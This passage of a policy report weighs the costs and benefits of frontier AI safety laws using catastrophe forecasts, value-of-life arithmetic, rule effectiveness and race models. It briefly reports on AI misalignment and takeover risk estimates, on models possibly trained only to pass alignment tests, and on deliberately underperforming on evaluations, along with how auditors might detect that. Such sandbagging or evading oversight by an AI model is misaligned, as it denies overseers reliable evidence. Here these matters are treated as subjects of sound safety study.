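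In October, the evaluation group METR published an assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

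In November METR reviewed the section on AI that automates AI research, this time with much more access to private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

"Low" is too vague to use in a calculation. It could mean a 0.01% chance or a 0.5% chance, and the sample rule's benefit would be 50 times larger at 0.5%. METR agreed that the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, so the risk could rise as the models improve. Evidence that the safeguards worked would have been more reassuring about the rest of the decade.

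### From forecasts to dollars

The Effective Altruism Forum post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* turns the tournament's figures into money with Shulman and Thornley's method. It uses the superforecasters' medians, a VSL of $7 million and a discount rate of 3%. It then values removing 1% of the starting risk, which is much less than one percentage point. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, the steps are roughly:

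- 0.73% × 10% of 375 million Americans = 274,000 expected deaths
- 1% of 274,000 × $7 million = $19 billion
- $19 billion ÷ 1.03^28 = $8.4 billion

| Value to the US of removing 1% of the AI risk | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | $0.2 billion | $8.4 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Extinction | $0.02 billion | $3.4 billion | $10.5 billion |

The value for catastrophe falls after 2050 even though the probability nearly triples, because another 50 years of discounting divides the benefit by more than four. Using the AI experts' 5% estimate for 2050 would raise the $8.4 billion to about $57 billion.

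The choice of date matters more here than the choice of forecasters. On the superforecasters' figures, a program would need to remove about 1.2% of the risk of catastrophe through 2050 to be worth $10 billion, but about half of the risk through 2030. A supporter and an opponent of the program could therefore both cite the tournament accurately and reach opposite conclusions by using different dates.

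The post says its calculations are unchecked. They also err on the low side because they assume the minimum death toll of 10% and place every death at the end of the period. More importantly, they don't show the cost of removing 1% of the risk. The post says it is fairly likely that some measures could do this for less than it is worth, but doesn't name any.

### The sample rule at four probabilities

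Suppose the sample rule removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill one million Americans. Only the baseline probability changes:

| Baseline probability over the decade | Expected benefit | Cost | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.1 billion | $10 billion | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $10 billion | 0.1 |
| 1% | $10 billion | $10 billion | 1 |
| 10% | $100 billion | $10 billion | 10 |

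The benefit is proportional to the probability because the other two factors stay the same. Effectiveness times loss is 10% of $10 trillion, or $1 trillion, so

expected benefit = baseline probability × $1 trillion

Each percentage point of risk adds $10 billion to the sample rule's benefit and nothing to its cost, and the rule passes at any probability above 1%. In Jones's model, doubling the risk from 1% to 2% raised the best spending level by only about half, because each extra dollar buys less safety and hurts consumers more. The sample rule has a fixed size, so neither effect slows the growth of its net benefit as risk rises.

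Two experts using the estimates at opposite ends of the table would differ by a factor of a thousand on the rule's benefits. One expects a cent of benefit for each dollar of cost, and the other expects ten dollars. Both should support the rule if it cost less than $100 million and oppose it if it cost more than $100 billion, but they should disagree at any cost in between. Better evidence on the VSL wouldn't bring them closer, since doubling the VSL doubles both estimates. Disagreements of this kind are common. In one project with 22 participants, AI specialists concerned about the danger put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

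Averaging the two opinions doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which average is used. The ordinary average of 0.01% and 10% is about 5%, which gives a benefit of $50 billion, enough for the rule to pass. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for combining very different probabilities, is 0.32% and gives $3.2 billion, so the rule fails. The ordinary average is the natural choice for someone who gives both experts an equal chance of being right, but it depends almost entirely on the higher estimate. For the same reason, using the mean instead of the median from the first question in the researcher survey more than triples the benefit.

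Larger catastrophes leave more room for agreement. If a tenth of Americans died, the loss would be $340 trillion, and a rule that was 10% effective would pass on most of the median forecasts for 2030:

| Median forecast for 2030 | Probability | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | $3.4 billion |
| Experts, 2026 panel, slow progress | 0.08% | $27 billion |
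| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | $119 billion |
| Experts, 2026 panel, rapid progress | 1% | $340 billion |

Only the first is less than the rule's full ten-year cost. People who accept any of the other three have less reason to argue about the probability and more reason to ask whether 10% effectiveness is realistic. The estimates split again for extinction by 2030, where the rule's benefit would be $0.34 billion using the superforecasters' 2022 figure and $68 billion using the AI experts'.

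### Evidence that could narrow the range

Some evidence about how likely catastrophe is will arrive without any effort. By 2030 we will know whether AI progress was slow or rapid, and the median expert's estimate of the risk for 2050 differs fivefold between the two cases. That evidence would come late for a decision on a rule now, but legislators could write a review date into the rule.

Smaller disasters would also provide evidence about the risk of catastrophe. If AI caused several events with 50 or more deaths, analysts could estimate how often they happen and how quickly they are growing. Extrapolating from those events to one with a million deaths would still be uncertain. Some forecasters in the 2026 panel expected early disasters to push governments into protective action before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, more small disasters might even go with a lower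 risk of a very large one.

Researchers can also look for more informative forecasting questions. In one project, they interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters to find events that would change people's minds about the risk of extinction. The resulting questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites, measured by how much the answers should shift superforecasters' estimates.

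The most direct evidence would come from inside the companies. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants outside investigators to generate new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions. METR has made a start with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

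Such evidence wouldn't have to produce a precise probability. At 10% effectiveness, the sample rule breaks even when the decade's risk of a million-death catastrophe is 1%. If the evidence convinced legislators that the risk was between 0.05% and 0.5%, the rule would fail throughout that range. If it convinced them that the risk was between 2% and 20%, the rule would pass throughout.

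## How much a rule would reduce the risk

Legislators who agree that the risk over the decade is 1% could still disagree about the sample rule, because it breaks even at that probability only if it removes a tenth of the risk. The fraction of AI catastrophe risk that a rule removes is the least studied number in the calculation, and nobody has measured it for any law.

Jones had no data on how much spending reduces the risk, so in his simulation he varied the effect from none of the risk removed to almost all of it. On average, spending a year's GDP removes about a quarter of the risk. His ranges give very little weight to the view that spending achieves almost nothing, even though they look neutral. Spending a year's GDP removes less than 1% of the risk in only about 6% of the draws.

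The sample rule's $10 billion is about 1/3,000 of a year's GDP. On Jones's main-case curve, spending that much would remove about 0.011% of the risk. The 10% assumed for the sample rule is roughly 900 times as much, which implies that a law reduces risk far more per dollar than a research budget does. That could be true, because a law can change how companies use their own much larger budgets, but anyone who uses 10% needs to justify it.

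### From a test result to a prevented disaster

A duty to test, report or submit to audits prevents a catastrophe only if several things go right in turn. The developer has to find the danger and report it truthfully. Someone with the power to act has to do so in time. And no rival abroad, or outside the rule for some other reason, can go on to cause the same harm. The odds below are invented, and each is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones did:

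| Step | Without the rule | With the rule | With the rule, slightly worse odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer finds the danger | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Developer reports it truthfully | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Someone acts in time | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| No rival causes the same harm | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All four | 4.5% | 14% | 9.1% |
| Effectiveness | | 10% | 4.8% |

Companies already test their models, so people would stop some dangers without the rule, and the rule gets credit only for the difference:

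effectiveness = (14% − 4.5%) / (100% − 4.5%) ≈ 10%

In the last column, three of the steps are five or ten percentage points lower. That modest amount of doubt cuts the rule's effectiveness by about half. At a 1% baseline risk and a loss of $10 trillion, the expected benefit falls from $10 billion to $4.8 billion, and the sample rule fails the cost-benefit test.

The chain can also understate how effective a rule is. A dangerous model may show several warning signs before it does serious harm. With three independent chances to get through the first three steps, and the same 50% chance that no rival interferes, effectiveness in the middle column rises from 10% to about 22%. The chain also leaves out deterrence. A company that knows it must publish its test results may take more care before it runs any tests.

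There is some evidence on the first step, and it favors testing. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Most thought AI would not match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, testing showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level by April 2025, years earlier than most respondents had expected.

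A company could still train its model to do badly on the tests. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, treats this as a real danger but says auditors could probably detect it, for instance by training the model further on the tested tasks to see whether its scores jump.

A reporting rule needs to make clear which incidents count. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents, but four years later there is still no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Frontier AI rules that refer to a "critical safety incident" could have the same problem.

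Who receives the report also matters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considers, among other things, whether the agency that collects reports should also be the regulator, and whether to collect near misses. American pilots can report near misses in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. An AI company has more reason to call an event minor if it reports to the agency that could fine it. These lessons can help a legislature strengthen this step, but they don't provide a percentage for the formula.

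The weakest step may be the one at which someone has to act. In the federal framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test each frontier model before its release. But the center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if it missed its deadline. If the center had too few staff to keep up, the rule would do little to improve this step.

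*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds a similar problem in the companies' own safety frameworks, which don't cover how labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would respond together after something went wrong. No one has authority over all of them, and they might be discussing a joint response for the first time during a crisis.

Other fields have prepared better. The International Health Regulations set time limits for reporting outbreaks, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has standard categories for nuclear incidents. Mengesha proposes a registry in which companies and agencies would file their planned responses to specific scenarios, possibly with a bond they would lose if they failed to act. Vague thresholds undermine this kind of coordination. In experiments modeled on climate negotiations, players who wanted to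 cooperate contributed too little when they didn't know where the disaster threshold was.

### What the RAND panel rated

RAND's study of 24 specialists comes closest to an expert verdict on which kinds of law would help. It used the Delphi method, in which experts can revise their answers between rounds. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, the panel judged how desirable and feasible 11 categories of legal and policy measures were as ways to make an AI catastrophe less likely.

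The panel was unsure about most of the categories and grew more skeptical about their feasibility as the rounds went on. It found two categories most promising: incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. It rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest. The panel also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

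The low rating for audits is awkward for supporters of the Great American AI Act, whose main addition to the state laws is a system of audits. But the panel was judging feasibility as well as merit, so a measure that would work well can rank low because Congress will never pass it. In the cost-benefit formula, effectiveness means how much a rule reduces risk once it is in force. The experts also answered before California and New York passed their laws, which showed that at least some mandatory disclosure was feasible. None of the published findings is a percentage of risk removed, so an analyst can use them to compare types of rule but not to fill in the formula.

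According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the RAND study, the experts expected the measures to work best on AI developers (an average score of 3.3) and worst on malicious users (2.3). This is weak evidence, because the summary doesn't give the scale and puts the number of experts at 16 instead of 24. If the ranking is right, rules for developers would reduce the risk from engineered viruses less than the risk from accidents, except where the developer can stop the malicious user from getting help.

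### Estimates for particular measures

Williams and colleagues asked experts to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. Even with that capability, it fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against users who try to get around the safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

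Cutting the risk from 1.25% to 0.4% removes 68% of it. If the epidemic killed 100,000 Americans, a loss of $1 trillion, the cut would be worth $8.5 billion a year, far more than the sample rule's $1 billion. This is the strongest case anyone has made for a large effect from specific measures, but it is still a forecast, and the measures go well beyond what SB 53 requires. Part of the effect also comes from regulating DNA companies, which a frontier AI rule wouldn't cover.

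The forecasters have since been able to check some of their assumptions against a randomized trial of how access to AI affected laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. This changes the baseline probability but provides little evidence about what fraction of it the safeguards would remove.

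The largest estimate of how much a specific rule would reduce the risk of losing control over AI comes from the AI Futures Project. Under this rule, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk each company was creating, and the government would set a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. The group supposes that companies working at full speed would have a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that the limit would cut this to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. That is an effectiveness of 47%. The group offers the 75% and 40% figures as an example and says it is highly uncertain.

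Such a limit would also cost far more than an audit. The group thinks the United States could slow down for about a year before China caught up. If AI adds one percentage point to growth, a year's delay costs about $3.5 trillion over a decade. If the limit cut the risk of a takeover by 47%, and a takeover would kill every American, the limit would be worth that cost at any baseline risk above about 0.2%. The threshold would be higher if people might survive a takeover.

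*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a similarly wide range for the chance of an AI takeover, from 7% with the strongest political support for safety to 75% with almost no effort. These are one researcher's judgments about whole strategies, so they don't isolate the effect of any one law.

The results of Gan's compute-allocation model amount to an effectiveness of 32% or 44%, depending on the starting risk. They can't confirm the AI Futures Project's guess that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match that guess.

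### How developers respond to a safety rule

A developer that becomes safer may decide to go faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for a commercial prize. Each gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. At the start, the companies devote 50% of their computing power to research on stronger models and 5% to safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

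Gan then requires every company to put 25% into safety. The companies respond by raising their research share to 75%, taking the computing power from customers, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. In a related test, Gan makes safety research a quarter more productive. This would cut the risk to 63% if the companies kept their old pace, but they speed up and it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain.

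Gan applies the same model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan finds that it could lower the risk through better safety work but would not slow the race, because each company still gains as much by going faster. In the model, a common limit on the companies' research would cut the risk to 6% and stretch an 18-month race to 69 months. If the delay could last at most a year, the best common limit would cut the risk to 47%.

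The model uses an extreme scenario, an 18-month race that starts at 75% risk. Its companies also place no value on customers' business, so they give it up too easily. The size of their response is therefore doubtful, but the direction is plausible. An analyst who assumes that a rule won't change the companies' speed will probably overstate how much the rule reduces risk.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related result with two firms that choose their speed while safety knowledge grows steadily. Even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI, they can still both end up racing. Gan cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. If that is right, disclosure duties might reduce the risk even when no official acts on the reports, because companies would know more about how far ahead their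 rivals are.

Economists disagree about whether one company's caution would slow its rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three work, reports their view that competitors should slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only if the prize is large compared with what they would keep after losing; otherwise they may speed up. Both models give reason to prefer a law that binds every company over a pledge by one.

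### Development abroad and rules that could raise the risk

A national rule does not bind foreign developers, who could cause the same harm, and it could make them more likely to do so. Suppose 70% of the baseline risk comes from developers the rule covers and 30% from everyone else. If the rule cuts the risk from covered developers by a fifth and changes nothing else, it removes 14% of the total. If it also raises the risk from everyone else by a tenth, because they catch up or attract investment that would have gone to American companies, it removes 11%. If it instead raises their risk by half, the total risk goes up by 1%.

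How much room the United States has to slow down depends on its lead over China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because so much Chinese progress comes from copying them. On this view, an American slowdown would also slow China by leaving its companies less to copy or steal, and using the time to improve security might even lengthen the lead.

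*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes this effect in a two-country model and still finds that some domestic rules raise the global risk. In the model, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its early progress from the leader. A monthly risk limit, like the one the AI Futures Project prefers, lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe. But it slows the leader late in the race, so the follower can catch up when both countries have very powerful AI. A rule that lets companies use only older models for AI research has the same drawback. Restricting what the follower can copy gives the leader more time.

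The AI Futures Project wants the delay to come late because that is when the danger is greatest and AI can help most with safety research. Gan's result depends on the rival continuing to race despite the delay. So the same legal limit might halve the risk or increase it, depending mainly on what China does. Gan takes the starting lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, so those numbers don't explain the difference.

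A reporting law such as SB 53 is much less prone to this problem because it hardly slows anyone down. For the same reason, it provides little of the safety that a slowdown might bring.

Even a rule that works at first may not work for the full ten years. Sytsma (2026) shows in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* how controls weaken as chips and algorithms improve and more people can afford to reproduce a dangerous capability. Suppose a rule removes 20% of the risk at the start of the decade and its effect declines steadily to zero by the end. The rule removes 10% of the decade's total risk if the risk is the same every year, but only 2% if all the risk comes in the last two years. Sytsma suggests using the delay that controls provide to build defenses and to guard the other things an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the AI models are easy to get.

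Some rules could increase the risk even without a foreign rival. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources always make firms develop AI faster, but raise the chance of disaster only above a certain number of firms. When there are fewer firms, they may put enough of the extra money into safety to lower the risk. In that case, a tax on computing power, such as the one Jones suggests, could increase the risk. Splitting the same resources among more firms also raises the risk in their model, so a rule that broke up the largest developers might do the same.

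Inspections can have a similar drawback. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), verification slows the race while the technology is developing but causes instability near the end, when one side may try to break away. These results come from simplified models, and none is an estimate for a real law, but they are enough to rule out the assumption that a safety rule can't increase risk.

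### The sample rule with both numbers uncertain

The table gives the sample rule's expected benefit for the catastrophe that kills one million Americans, a loss of $10 trillion. Bold marks the cases where the benefit exceeds the rule's $10 billion cost:

| Baseline probability over the decade | 0.1% effective | 1% effective | 10% effective | 50% effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million | $500 million |
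| 0.1% | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| 1% | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion (breaks even) | **$50 billion** |
| 10% | $1 billion | $10 billion (breaks even) | **$100 billion** | **$500 billion** |

The benefits range from $1 million to $500 billion. Only three of the 16 cases pass outright, and each depends on either a high baseline risk or a very effective rule. If the catastrophe killed all 340 million Americans instead of one million, every benefit would be 340 times larger and 13 of the 16 cases would pass. However, few people who put the probability of a million deaths at 10% would also put the probability of extinction at 10%.

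A law's place in the table depends on what it requires. The 50% column applies only to strong measures, such as the AI Futures Project's legal limit or the full set of biological safeguards, and only if their supporters are right. Testing and reporting duties could reach 10% if every step in the chain goes fairly well, but 1% would also be a reasonable estimate. They can also be much cheaper than the sample rule. A rule costing about $12 million a year, the highest estimate for the Commerce Department's reporting proposal, would cost $120 million over the decade and pass in ten of the 16 cases.

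An analyst should use the rule's average effect, which may differ a lot from its most likely effect. If a legislator thinks the sample rule will probably achieve nothing but has a one-in-five chance of halving the risk, the right figure is a 10% reduction. The average should also include any chance that the rule does harm. If there is also a one-in-five chance that it raises the risk by a quarter, the figure drops to 5%.

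The rows and columns aren't independent either. Someone may set a high baseline because controlling advanced AI looks very difficult, and the same difficulty would make most rules less effective. In Gan's compute-allocation model, the same policy removes 44% of the risk when the baseline is 25%, but only 32% when it is 75%. The policy is still worth more in the second case, because it lowers the probability by 24 percentage points instead of 11. But the benefit only roughly doubles when the baseline triples, so an analyst who raises the baseline without lowering the percentage reduction would exaggerate the difference.

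## Whether dollar figures persuade legislators

The main political hope for putting a dollar value on AI catastrophes is that even an uncertain estimate can change a vote if legislators find the reasoning familiar. Federal agencies already value an avoided death at $10 million or more, so an official who rejects that value for AI has to explain why it is acceptable for car safety. Counting only living Americans avoids any appeal to distant generations. People who distrust predictions of doom may also accept the argument, because someone can accept a 1% risk while thinking that disaster almost certainly won't happen.

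### The airbag comparison

The economist Justin Wolfers brought this argument to a general audience in September 2026 with a newsletter column, "How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?" In *Behind Every Number is a Person* (2026), he summarized it using airbags as an example. Americans spend about $6 billion a year on airbags, which save roughly 5,000 lives. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $50 billion, and "nobody calls airbags a war on driving". He then applied the same logic to AI, citing Jones's suggestion to spend 1% of GDP, or more than $300 billion a year.

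Comparing AI safety spending to airbags is a good opening because few people will argue against airbags. Spending $300 billion a year on AI safety would have to avoid 30,000 expected deaths a year to break even, and 250,000 to match the return on airbags. But engineers can use crash records to estimate that airbags save 5,000 lives, while a legislator who asked for the equivalent figure for AI would get only a guess.

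Andrew Gounardes, the New York state senator who sponsored the RAISE Act, had already made the car-safety comparison without citing any prices. In a statement quoted in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), he asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags.

Jones's paper also received coverage in the New York Times, according to *An economist asked, how much should we spend to avoid the A.I. apocalypse?*, a notice from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Jones is a senior fellow. The coverage may have introduced legislators and their staff to the idea, but there is no sign yet that it has changed a vote.

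### Too many zeros

Five days after the airbag column, in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (2026), Wolfers was asked whether guardrails might mean losing the bet on AI, given how much of the American economy depends on it. He replied that people should get more comfortable with losing that bet. The investment amounts to a year or two of GDP growth, he said, and the trillions that investors might lose have "too few zeros" compared with the possible gains and losses from AI, which run to "quadrillions or quintillions of dollars".

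At $10 million each, the lives of eight billion people come to $80 quadrillion. To reach $1 quintillion, one would have to count 100 billion lives, including people who haven't been born, or add AI's economic gains far into the future. Either way, the argument would no longer rest on the modest assumptions that were supposed to make it persuasive.

Comparing the cost of guardrails with the total value at stake also ignores how much the guardrails would reduce the risk. If they cost $1 trillion, they break even only if they lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 3,400, counting only Americans, or 1 in 80,000, counting everyone. Wolfers doesn't estimate the reduction. He does say that how to share AI's gains is an ethical question on which his PhD gives him no extra authority. The same is true of whether to count foreigners and future people, and that choice can change the total far more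 than any economic assumption.

Some readers accept the reasoning but don't expect anyone to act on it. In *preventing the terminator scenario*, Klement explains Jones's results to investors, including the case where counting future generations justifies spending 29.5% of GDP. Klement asks whether the world will ever spend anything near enough, answers "Of course not", and calls the paper a theoretical exercise. American defense spending is around 3% of GDP, and a budget committee can't use a recommendation ten times that size, even if every member agrees with the premises.

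Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, criticizes the inputs to the extinction argument, using a standard formula in which risk is the hazard times the value exposed to it times the vulnerability of what is exposed. The exposure in the argument is every human life from some point in the next decade until the sun burns out, but the hazard is only "AI". Benthall considers that word too imprecise for a claim of that size, and considers much more mundane harms far more likely. Benthall also notes that the warnings have returned just as AI companies prepare to sell shares to the public.

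An advocate can answer the complaint about vagueness by putting a dollar value on a specific hazard, such as an engineered virus, as in the disaster scenarios that Carpenter and colleagues propose. The suspicion about motives is harder to answer with better calculations. In both cases, doubt about one factor in the calculation has led to doubt about the whole estimate.

Critics can also argue that anyone who takes cost per life seriously should fund global health charities before AI risk reduction. Some of these charities save a life for about $5,000, which is 1/2,000 of the $10 million that Jones and Wolfers use. The comparison is fair for a donor choosing between causes, but it is less relevant to an American agency, which compares safety measures for Americans with one another and already uses the $10 million figure to do so.

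### What California's legislators had in front of them

California's SB 53 shows that a frontier AI rule can advance far without a dollar estimate of its benefits. In August 2025, Encode (2025) and more than 30 other organizations urged the Assembly Appropriations Committee to pass the bill. They wrote that its cost was "greatly outweighed by the benefits of avoiding catastrophic harm", but did not estimate those benefits. The signatories included the AI Futures Project, which is willing to state large probabilities elsewhere.

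When the bill's supporters discussed money, they mostly argued that the bill would cost very little. They said the public computing cluster would cost nothing unless the legislature funded it, penalties could more than cover enforcement costs, and the largest developers were already doing most of what the bill required. This argument is close to the Institute for Progress's low-regret test, under which legislators need only agree that a measure is cheap or useful even if the danger never comes.

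The Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) considered only the state's costs in its analysis. It reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and some consultants. Planning the computing cluster would cost another $2.5 million. The committee included the cost of courtroom time, about $1,000 an hour, but did not put a dollar value on avoiding a catastrophe.

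A break-even figure would have been easy to add. At a VSL of $10 million, the department's spending of $2 million a year breaks even if it prevents one expected death every five years. Over a decade, the $20 million would break even if it lowered the chance of a million-death catastrophe by 2 in a million. Developers' compliance costs would raise that threshold, but probably not enough to alarm a legislator who already thought the danger was real.

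The policy committee made its case with examples in a long analysis of the final bill (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The analysis describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students using chatbots identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, and an AI system for drug design that generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons in less than six hours after researchers reversed its goal. The committee acknowledged that experts disagree considerably about the risk from rogue AI, and gave no probability for it. The analysis mentions fifty deaths and $1 billion only as the legal definition of a catastrophic risk.

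The opponents quoted in the analysis did not dispute the size of the danger either. Business groups objected to exempting smaller developers, to the risk of exposing trade secrets, and to a possible $1 million fine for a paperwork error. Before the final votes, the bill's authors removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An estimate of what the audits would save might have been useful at that point, because without one legislators could see the audits' burden more clearly than their benefit.

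Dollar values for an avoided catastrophe don't seem to have played a part in the debates over SB 1047, the RAISE Act or the federal bills of 2026, but the records are long and someone may have offered one in testimony.

### Opponents' numbers

SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, drew a set of figures from the other side. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), which appears on a California Chamber of Commerce website, predicts that "substantial portions" of the state's AI industry would close or leave. It lists what California could lose:

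- 111,259 jobs paying $24.0 billion a year
- $1.86 billion a year in state income tax from those workers
- part of the $17.6 billion that the state collected in capital gains taxes in 2023

These totals have the same flaw as quoting a $3,400 trillion loss from extinction without a probability. Encina Advisors never estimate what share of the jobs would leave, and they concede that the loss is hard to quantify. The jobs figure also covers an official category that includes most research in engineering and the physical and life sciences, so many of those workers have nothing to do with AI. The analysis also miscalculates the rise in capital gains taxes from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32%, when it is 132%.

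Even an accurate count of departing jobs would measure California's loss more than the country's. Encina Advisors expects that companies would prefer moving to other states over moving overseas, so much of the $24 billion in wages would go to those states. A national cost-benefit analysis would count the cost of relocating and any lost productivity. But a California legislator answers to Californians, and may care more about the state's tax revenue than about a small reduction in the risk to everyone.

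Opponents of AI rules don't always need numbers to make their case. The coalition letter in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* warned that the RAISE Act would create "substantial obstacles to innovation", but New York passed a version of the act anyway.

Newsom's veto message suggests that putting a dollar value on catastrophe would not have saved SB 1047. He agreed that California should not wait for a major disaster before acting, but he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He also wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". A value of a statistical life (VSL) puts a dollar figure on deaths but provides no evidence about which models might cause them.

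The official process also makes costs easier to see than benefits. In January 2026, California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) and the state's finance director reviewed a proposed ballot measure to create an AI safety commission that could delay some new capabilities. They estimated that it would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees on AI companies, and warned that its effects on tax revenue were uncertain. The review covers only government finances, so it leaves out any deaths the commission might prevent.

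### How people respond to large numbers and wide ranges

People's concern about a catastrophe doesn't grow in proportion to the number of deaths, though the cost-benefit formula counts 340 million deaths as 340 times worse than one million. In an experiment from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues found a related effect with human lives in 1997. People valued a program that would save 4,500 refugees less when the refugees lived in a larger camp, where 4,500 was a smaller share of the population.

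Government officials show the same tendency. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (2024), Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell asked US government policymakers to value programs with different impacts. Doubling a program's impact raised the value they placed on it by only about a quarter. If that pattern held over a much wider range, 340 times as many deaths would seem only about seven times as bad.

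Toma and Bell also tested two simple remedies. They showed two programs side by side, and they converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person affected. With these aids, doubling the impact raised the valuation by more than 40%. So a legislator may learn more from hearing that the sample rule costs each American about $3 a year, alongside the cost and effect of a familiar safety rule, than from hearing a total in the trillions.

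Admitting uncertainty may damage trust less than advocates fear. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) showed people statistics on subjects such as unemployment and migration. A numerical range lowered trust only slightly, while a vague verbal warning that the figure was uncertain lowered it more. But those ranges were narrow. A committee told that a rule's benefit lies between $1 million and $500 billion, as in the sample rule's million-death case, may conclude that nobody knows the benefit.

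The most relevant evidence on legislators themselves is a field experiment on AI policy by Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). They worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators, sending some a story and others expert information. Stories were about as effective as expert information at getting legislators to engage with the material. The study measured whether legislators followed links or signed up for an event, which is weak evidence of how they would vote, but the result fits the California committee's reliance on examples.

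Politicians respond to evidence that a policy works. In 2021, Jonas Hjort and colleagues reported an experiment in which some Brazilian mayors learned of research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' towns became about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. That policy was cheap, and researchers had measured its effect. Supporters of a frontier AI rule can often show that it is cheap too, but they can't yet point to a measured effect. Nobody seems to have tested whether putting a dollar value on an AI catastrophe changes a legislator's support for a rule.

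### The social cost of carbon

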